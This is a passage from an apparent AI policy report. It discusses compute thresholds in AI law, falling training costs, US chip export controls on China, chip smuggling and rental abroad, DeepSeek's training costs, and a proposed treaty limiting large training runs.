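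A critic in the comments thought that such wide variation showed the method was unreliable. Scher removed two models that the critic suspected of distorting the results, and the weighted average fell to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. The critic's own forecast implied that the compute needed to match DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp would fall about thirteenfold in the following year, so the two disagreed less than they had thought. But the critic warned that newer models may do well partly because developers train them for the tests, which makes catch-up look faster than it is.

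More elaborate statistics don't remove the problem. Ho's 2025 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly untrue, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Price data are also hard to interpret. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the yearly fall in the price of using AI of a given ability at 9× to 900×, but those figures include cheaper chips, changes in what companies charge, and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. Adjusted for hardware, the algorithmic part was about 3× a year for open-weight models on a test of graduate-level science.

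It is also unclear where the gains come from. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. The argument rests mostly on experience in the field, but it would help explain a gap that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues describe in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 study implied that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold when they tested the main inventions of that period on small models and added others from published research.

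Much of the missing improvement seems to appear only in large training runs. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Estimates for modern models require extrapolating a very long way from these runs, so the exact numbers are doubtful. But if the pattern holds, a developer with little compute gains less from new methods than the headline rates imply.

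A law meant to track a dangerous capability has to cover later developers who reach it as well as the first. The relevant rate is therefore catch-up, or how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A rate of roughly 10× to 20× a year seems more plausible than 3× or 60×, but the evidence is too weak to justify writing that figure into a statute. Even at 3× a year, California's compute threshold would cover a given capability for only a few years.

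### Who gains from cheaper training

Cheaper training helps small developers, but it helps the largest ones too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of what happens when both benefit. A developer's money buys a certain amount of compute, and the compute produces a certain performance:

compute = f_h(money)

performance = f_a(compute) = f_a(f_h(money))

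The function f_h depends on the price of hardware and f_a on the quality of the algorithms. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve over time, so the same money buys better performance every year. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017, but only $5 by 2021.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. Under the access effect, a fixed level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. Under the performance effect, a fixed amount of money buys a higher level of performance, so every developer's best model improves.

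Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reach today, and three developers have $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000 to spend on training. If hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper and algorithms get 3 times more efficient each year, the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. The access effect is that the $10 million developer can reach the capability after 3.2 years and the $100,000 developer after 6.4. The performance effect is that, after 3.2 years, the $1 billion developer can train a model that would cost $100 billion today, which may give that developer a dangerous capability nobody has seen before.

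So the largest spenders tend to encounter new dangers before everyone else. In the Firefox case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the hacking abilities months before GLM-5.3 did. In the 2025 version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments should watch the largest developers closely and use the delay to prepare. For example, a leading developer might use its better model to find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well where attack is easier than defence. Even a very good model for predicting protein shapes may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

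The model makes three simplifying assumptions: every developer's budget stays constant, everyone gets the same improvements at the same time, and nobody uses a model that somebody else trained. In reality, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret, which puts them further ahead. The third assumption fails most badly for proliferation, because some developers publish their weights, which lets people with no training budget use a model without training one themselves.

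The rule that leading developers reach new capabilities first has exceptions, such as the small, specialised models that worried Sastry and colleagues. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. The lower threshold for biological models in Biden's order was meant to cover such cases, but at 10²³ FLOP it was about a thousand times too high to cover AlphaFold.

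### Will the leaders stay ahead?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the performance effect fades. Their "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every training run. The leader starts with the same budget but multiplies it by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms.

To compare the resulting models they use loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Lower is better. Loss falls as training compute, C, rises:

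loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

More compute cannot bring a model's loss below 1.7, because human writing is partly unpredictable. As both developers approach that floor, the leader's maximum possible advantage shrinks. With Gundlach and colleagues' values, the gap in loss is widest after about 3.3 years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much as the meek developer. After ten years, the leader is spending about $340 million on a run and the meek developer still $1,000, but the gap is less than half its maximum.

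The mathematics is sound, but a small gap in loss may accompany a large gap in ability. Very little ordinary text contains arithmetic, so a model that learns to add hardly improves its average loss. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this. They also calculate that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with several steps, where a slightly higher error rate at each step compounds. Cyberattacks usually have many steps, and a slight advantage over the defender can decide the outcome.

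The fixed floor is also less relevant to newer models, because it comes from training a model to imitate a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, such as getting past a program's defences, and a model can in principle become much better at such problems than any human writer. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their model applies to this kind of training.

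The meek argument also assumes that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms. The later experiments on transformers, which Gundlach also led, suggest that the larger developer benefits more. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best performance developers can get after post-training still rises steadily with the compute used to train the original model. That finding is compatible with the meek argument, which allows for continued but shrinking gains, but it gives no sign that compute has stopped mattering.

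The evidence in *Meek Models* is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best have come close to the best models at any price. This shows that good models have become cheap to run, though some of them may owe their quality to distillation from expensive ones. For training, *Meek Models* had to use the number of parameters as a stand-in for compute, and the gap between small and large models looked constant or even growing. The paper calls the data inconclusive.

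Pilz and colleagues seem closer to right about the next few years, at least for abilities that developers can keep improving through trial and error. *Meek Models* is more convincing for tasks with a natural ceiling, which Pilz and colleagues also recognise. Once a model reads handwritten digits almost perfectly, for example, spending more doesn't improve it, and everyone else catches up.

The disagreement has limited bearing on thresholds because both papers accept the access effect. A group that can afford to train a model capable of designing a pathogen is dangerous even if a company has a better model. The leaders' advantage matters more for defence, since leaders who keep it can continue to offer protection against weaker models. If the advantage shrinks, governments have what Gundlach and colleagues call a "governance window", a period in which a few large organisations hold the most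 capable models and rules can be aimed at them. After that period, limits on total compute may no longer keep those abilities from spreading.

### A measure of risk or a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As Ansari summarises her argument, more compute does not always make a model riskier, and the relationship between compute and risk changes as methods improve. Thresholds also do not account for how people use a model after training. Hooker concludes that thresholds are shortsighted and likely to miss the models that do harm.

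*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds only as a first filter, which selects models for closer examination. That examination should then decide what the developer has to do. Compute has advantages over the alternatives here because developers can calculate it cheaply before training, whereas they cannot test a model until it exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) adds that a high threshold puts very little burden on the industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year.

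This answers Hooker's complaint about large but harmless models. If the filter selects one, its developer only has to do some unnecessary paperwork. The complaint about small but dangerous models still stands, because the filter never selects them for a closer look.

How much this matters depends on what else a law contains. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above the threshold. California's SB 53 has no similar provision, so it excludes any model below 10²⁶ FLOP, however capable. Heim and Koessler's defence of compute as a first filter therefore fits the European law much better than the Californian one.

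### Repairs

The obvious fix is to update the threshold regularly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that an expert panel revise it, and notes that the Commission can already update the European threshold without a full vote in Parliament. California's lawmakers were more cautious and, according to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, removed a provision allowing the Attorney General to adjust a definition by regulation. Instead, a state department will recommend changes each year, and the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them.

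But reformers disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, while Barnett argues that a threshold has to come down as training gets more efficient. Each is right for a different kind of law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about 5× a year, so a law meant to cover only the frontier has to keep raising its threshold. A law meant to cover every model with a given dangerous capability has to lower its threshold as that capability takes less compute to achieve. If both thresholds start at 10²⁶ FLOP, the first should be 2.5 × 10²⁷ after two years, and the second should be 10²⁴ if the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 each year. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, and lowering it adds to the number of models regulators have to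 deal with, which Kumar and Manning already forecast will grow rapidly.

Lawmakers could instead base duties on what a model can do. This is closer to what concerns them, and it would cover a small distilled model as easily as a huge one. But it depends on testing, with all its difficulties, and developers can't know before training whether the law will apply. SB 53 takes a weak form of this approach. It requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets each company choose its own standard. A stronger law would require testing above a fairly low compute threshold and base any further duties on the results. Heim and Koessler suggest roughly this approach, which would need far more testers than governments now have.

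A third approach is to regulate companies based on their revenue or spending, which are easier to check than compute. A large developer can't avoid a rule about its revenue by distilling its models. New York's original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended law uses California's revenue test. In both states, the company must also have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the revenue test narrows the law's coverage without extending it to smaller models. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 covered some models below the compute threshold and set the revenue threshold at $100 million rather than $500 million.

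Even a test based only on the company would miss a small, well-equipped laboratory with few customers, or a group that downloads a finished model and alters it. It suits laws about how large developers behave, such as whether they protect their weights from theft, but it is much less useful once copies of a capable model are circulating widely.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts whom Governor Newsom convened, describes thresholds as "pragmatic compromises" between what lawmakers want to regulate and what they can measure. California's legislature seems to have understood this compromise, since it wrote in the opening of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The first official recommendations on whether to change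 the law's definitions are due by 1 January 2027.

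## United States chip export controls on China, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022, the United States has made it harder for AI laboratories in China to get chips, mainly through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the rules and grants the licences.

### The rules and their reversals

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded two limits at once. One was on arithmetic speed, which BIS measures as total processing performance (TPP):

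TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits to put different formats on one scale. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The other limit, 600 gigabytes a second, was on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that BIS thought AI ability came from raw processing power and from networking many chips together.

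The rules also covered chipmaking machines. Suppliers needed a licence to equip Chinese factories to make processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, or advanced memory chips. Americans also needed a licence to help run such factories. The United States aimed to make it hard for China both to buy the best chips and to learn to make them.

Nvidia soon designed two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which matched the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. When BIS closed this loophole in October 2023, it dropped connection speed as a test and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a grey zone below the main limit, where exporters only had to notify BIS. Nvidia gave the H20 a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which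 the grey zone began for a chip of its density.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Free until late 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | By licence, case by case since January 2026 |
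| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | Restricted |

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended chip export licensing to the whole world and divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, of which China was the only important market, could buy practically none. Nearly every other country got a quota of 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with more for trusted companies. The Framework also controlled the export of some model weights. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected total chip sales to hold up fairly well because American cloud companies would build many of the data centres instead.

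The Framework never took effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Framework, and did not replace it with anything comparable for 18 months.

US policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to export the H20, and in July it agreed to allow sales. The Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip. In December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's arithmetic speed, and that the US government would take 25% of the sales revenue.

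BIS turned this into a licensing policy on 13 January 2026. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200 but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, 2026). Sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. Buyers must also vet their own customers, including anyone who would use the chips remotely, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

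The latest rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers chips outside China. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. Sites already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally scraps most of the Diffusion Framework.

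The rule has large exemptions. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the United States need no licence for the five countries if they file monthly reports, and that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media are exempt. She also quotes an unusual statement by BIS that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

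The two policies are not very consistent. In principle, a Chinese company can now get permission to own H200s in Shanghai, but a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to rent that company more than about 760 of them.

### Where China's computing power comes from

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counted the chips available to Chinese companies up to early 2026. It measured them in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's top arithmetic speed with that of an H100. The table regroups those figures by how the chips got past the controls.

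| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bought before October 2022 | 63,000 | 2% |
| Redesigned foreign chips, bought legally | 400,000 | 14% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | |

The 90% range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague independently reached nearly the same total by working backwards from what Chinese models need for training and for serving users. This agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk expects to be right only within a factor of ten.

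Chips bought before the controls, about 198,000 Nvidia A100s and a few thousand AMD chips, are now a small part of China's stock. China bought far more redesigned chips that the controls did not yet cover. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS restricted those models, and about 1.5 million H20s after that.

The table understates the importance of the H20s by counting each as only 15% of an H100. Generating text depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read from its memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 very fast memory. ChinaTalk rates the H20 as arguably better than an H100 for running models.

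### Smuggling

Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so smugglers only have to hide how the chips get there. Typically, a company in Southeast Asia orders servers, claiming it will use them itself, and brokers then send them to China.

The largest prosecution concerns the American server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse several employees of selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to a front company that redirected them to China, and allege that $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025. Separately, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved in court that the remaining chips went to China.

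Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first adds up public allegations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch discounts them for exaggeration and for shipments that never arrived, then scales them up to account for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles.

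The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would account for about a third of the computing power physically in China.

The estimate depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for almost nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch's list. New information about either could change the estimate substantially. Epoch also had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It chose a median of 25%, partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. An earlier estimate by the think tank CNAS (2025), of about 140,000 chips in 2024, is close to Epoch's figure for that year, but it provides limited support because Epoch took much of its second method from CNAS.

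Customs records give more independent evidence. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. More recently, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips.

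Given the customs gap and the prosecutions, the number of chips diverted to China is unlikely to be trivial. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long said there was no evidence of diversion, arguing that the company's largest servers weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, contradicted him, according to Quartz.

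### Checking where the chips are

Exporters usually lose sight of a chip after selling it. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, propose a cheap way to check on it from a distance. Each chip would hold a secret key that its owner cannot copy. A trusted server nearby would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign the number with its key and send it back. The server would time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fibre signals cover about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

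greatest possible distance ≈ 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

Suppose a company claims that its chips are in Johor, across the water from Singapore. If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away by fibre. A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but a smuggler can't make it seem closer without extracting the key from the chip.

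The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some kind of location check on exported chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from network delays. The software is optional, so smugglers will not use it. A mandatory scheme would have to treat any chip that fails to report its location as suspicious, and it would do little about chips already in China.

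Nvidia has opposed any feature that would let outsiders disable its chips, and Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20. Customers who fear such features may choose Chinese chips instead. But checking a chip's location by measuring signal delay doesn't require a way to shut the chip off, so a law could require location checks without requiring a shutdown feature.

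### Renting chips abroad

Location checks do not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that are in a permitted location. The company can send its program and data over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and get the finished model back the same way. This was generally legal until November 2026. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlyTek, which was under American sanctions, used A100 chips through cloud providers early on. By February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance".

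Some Chinese companies bought chips through subsidiaries in Southeast Asia. According to Quartz (2026), the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Framework made this possible. In May 2026, BIS stated that such purchases had needed a licence since 2023. Hundreds of thousands of chips may already have reached the subsidiaries before that statement, according to industry estimates that Asia Times attributes to Reuters.

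ChinaTalk estimates that remote access accounts for about a million H100-equivalents, but this is its least certain figure, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest item is a cluster in Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. None of the four big American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their computing power serves Chinese customers.

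The delay in sending data to and from China probably doesn't prevent Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs, as a ChinaTalk reader pointed out after the publication suggested it would. During training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the building, and a delay of a fraction of a second in sending progress reports to an engineer in Beijing matters little. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers that it reached through Thailand. Gear Live stresses that this remains an allegation.

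BIS's legal powers are clearest when goods cross a border, and renting chips remotely doesn't move goods. The November rule instead controls the shipment of chips to the data centre. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the renting directly. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it had not become law by early December.

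Gear Live reports that critics of such rules argue they only move demand for computing power elsewhere, because other companies will serve the Chinese customers that American companies turn away. For now, those companies would mostly need Nvidia's chips, and the November rule also applies to those chips after they are resold. The objection will be stronger when another supplier can provide chips of similar quality in bulk.

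### Chips made in China

Huawei is the main Chinese supplier. ChinaTalk credits it with about 1.25 million AI processors, equivalent to 700,000 H100s, and other Chinese companies with another 200,000 or so. Some of Huawei's progress came from abroad. TSMC cut off Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, in 2024 after researchers found a TSMC-made part in a Huawei AI processor. In July 2026, C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) still listed customer screening by overseas chip factories as an unresolved gap, and the November rule tightened those checks.

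Sales of Chinese chips are growing fast. According to the research firm IDC, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up 86% from a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000. *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), from the investor's blog AdValorem, takes these figures from a Reuters report. Chip counts make companies with weaker chips look stronger than they are.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor, and the United States restricted exports of it to China in December 2024. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that this memory makes up about half the manufacturing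 cost of an Nvidia AI chip. China also cannot buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. The controls on manufacturing therefore seem to have held better than the controls on finished chips, perhaps because finished chips are small enough to smuggle through Malaysia.

### DeepSeek V3 and R1

The argument over whether the controls work intensified in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests, and newspapers reported that it had cost less than $6 million. Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion on 27 January.

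The number came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the base model from which DeepSeek made R1. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for 57 days, a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $5.6 million. The training used a third of the computing power set as the European threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

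DeepSeek said its reported training cost excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and used a rental price for chips that the company owned. At around $30,000 each, the 2,048 H800s alone would have cost about $60 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s, and that its servers cost $1.6 billion.

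Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 and used 512 H800s, according to an article that DeepSeek's researchers published in *Nature* in September 2025. They also disclosed that the company owned A100s and had used them for preparatory work. The sums are credible for two training runs, but comparing them with the entire budgets of American companies was a mistake.

Opponents concluded that the controls had failed, or even backfired. DeepSeek's engineers had trained with 8-bit numbers to reduce computation and written special code to cope with the H800's slow connections, and they might not have done so if they had had unlimited H100s. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster.

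Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew the opposite lesson in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He argued that training had already been getting cheaper every year, and that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older. He also argued that better methods would lead companies to spend more on training, because each dollar would buy a better model. He thought it mattered most whether China could obtain the millions of chips he expected the next generations of models to need. Both men had money at stake, since Nvidia wanted to sell to China and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek.

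Amodei has the better case on what V3 shows about the rules. The H800 was legal to sell until October 2023, so V3 revealed a gap in the first version of the controls, which BIS had since closed. But V3 also weakens the case that chip controls can prevent a capable model from being built at all. It was trained on 2,048 chips, about 0.3% of the number that Epoch estimates smugglers delivered by the end of 2025. A Chinese developer could repeat the run today on rented chips without exceeding the November limit, because about 758 chips with the H800's arithmetic speed total just under 12 million TPP and could finish the run in about five months.

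### Have the controls slowed China?

Since 2022, according to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The gap is widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

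The controls did not create all of this gap, since American companies had more money and would have bought more chips in any case. But Chinese developers do say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to its having used less training compute than the leading closed models. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving existing customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

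Lin's complaint is that a shortage of chips limits how many things a company can do at once, and this is probably the controls' largest effect. A laboratory short of chips can still train one good model, but it will run fewer experiments on the next one. It may also have to turn users away, as DeepSeek did in February 2025 when it stopped accepting new payments from developers because its servers were full.

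For a rough estimate of the delay a shortage might cause, suppose a Chinese developer has one-seventh of an American rival's computing power, in line with the national shares, and has to wait for better methods to make up the difference. If the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold a year, the wait is log 7 ÷ log 10 years, or about ten months. If it falls threefold a year, the wait is about 21 months. A developer that puts a larger share of its chips into one training run, or rents more computing power abroad, will wait less.

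The case against the controls is that they speed up China's self-reliance. Chinese customers who cannot count on Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. The sales figures for 2026 fit this argument. But China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before 2022, and although the controls may well have strengthened its resolve, lifting them doesn't seem to weaken it. The Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington had allowed them again, and the Institute for Security and Technology found no sign that the offer of H200s had altered China's push for its own chips. If that pattern holds, selling more chips now would give Chinese laboratories more computing power without slowing Huawei much.

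Chinese chips have also been difficult to train on. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that only two of the entirely Chinese-built models it counted were trained on Chinese chips. Training on them will presumably get easier with practice, so the argument about self-reliance is stronger over ten years than over three.

The claim about efficiency is harder to test, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with more chips. Scarcity gives engineers a reason to use chips more efficiently, but leaves them fewer for the experiments that lead to better methods. DeepSeek also published many of its techniques, so its American competitors could use them on far larger clusters.

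### A rival state and everyone else

The controls have looked reasonably effective so far at holding back a rival state. Hundreds of thousands of chips have reached China despite them, but a government that wants a lead over China benefits from every chip that is stopped or delayed. For this purpose, stopping half the chips is roughly half as useful as stopping all of them.

Partial success is worth much less when the aim is to keep a dangerous capability away from everyone, because one developer with enough chips can train a model and publish it. Z.ai has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations, since January 2025, but it still trained GLM-5.3 and published the weights 19 months after being listed. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work against such releases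 only at certain chokepoints.

The controls may still help a little with the second aim. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so delaying Chinese laboratories probably also delays when anyone can download a model with a given capability. But the chip shortage could also encourage open releases, because a company without enough chips to serve users worldwide has more reason to let others run its models.

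Once a model's weights are public, chip export controls do little to limit who can use it. The controls restrict sales to particular countries because of what those countries' governments and companies might do, but a criminal group could be anywhere. A buyer in London needs no American licence to order the few chips required to run GLM-5.3.

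## A proposed treaty to halt large training runs, and training over the internet

American export controls limit who can buy chips, but not what American companies train. A treaty could apply to everyone. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

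The treaty's proponents define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. They believe nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and they want governments to stop anyone from building one until somebody does, which could take decades. Their aim goes well beyond slowing the spread of AI models, but the treaty would control computing power about as strictly as possible.

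### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit other members. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports it first, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
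| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The proposed ban would start at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek V3 used about three times as much compute as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can tell in advance how much training makes a model dangerous, and because methods would probably improve before any treaty took effect.

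Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The weights of many are public, and the draft treaty accepts that people will keep running them. Its limit on further training would only prevent large improvements to them. GLM-5.3 would therefore stay in circulation, and people could still remove its safeguards, because that takes far less than 10²³ FLOP.

Each country would have to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under inspection within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters above the threshold might have to move their chips to a declared site and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

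The number 16 follows from the training limits. Using 8-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, sixteen of them manage

16 × 10¹⁵ = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second

They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. One hidden cluster could therefore complete a run that its owner should have reported, but a prohibited run would be very slow. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

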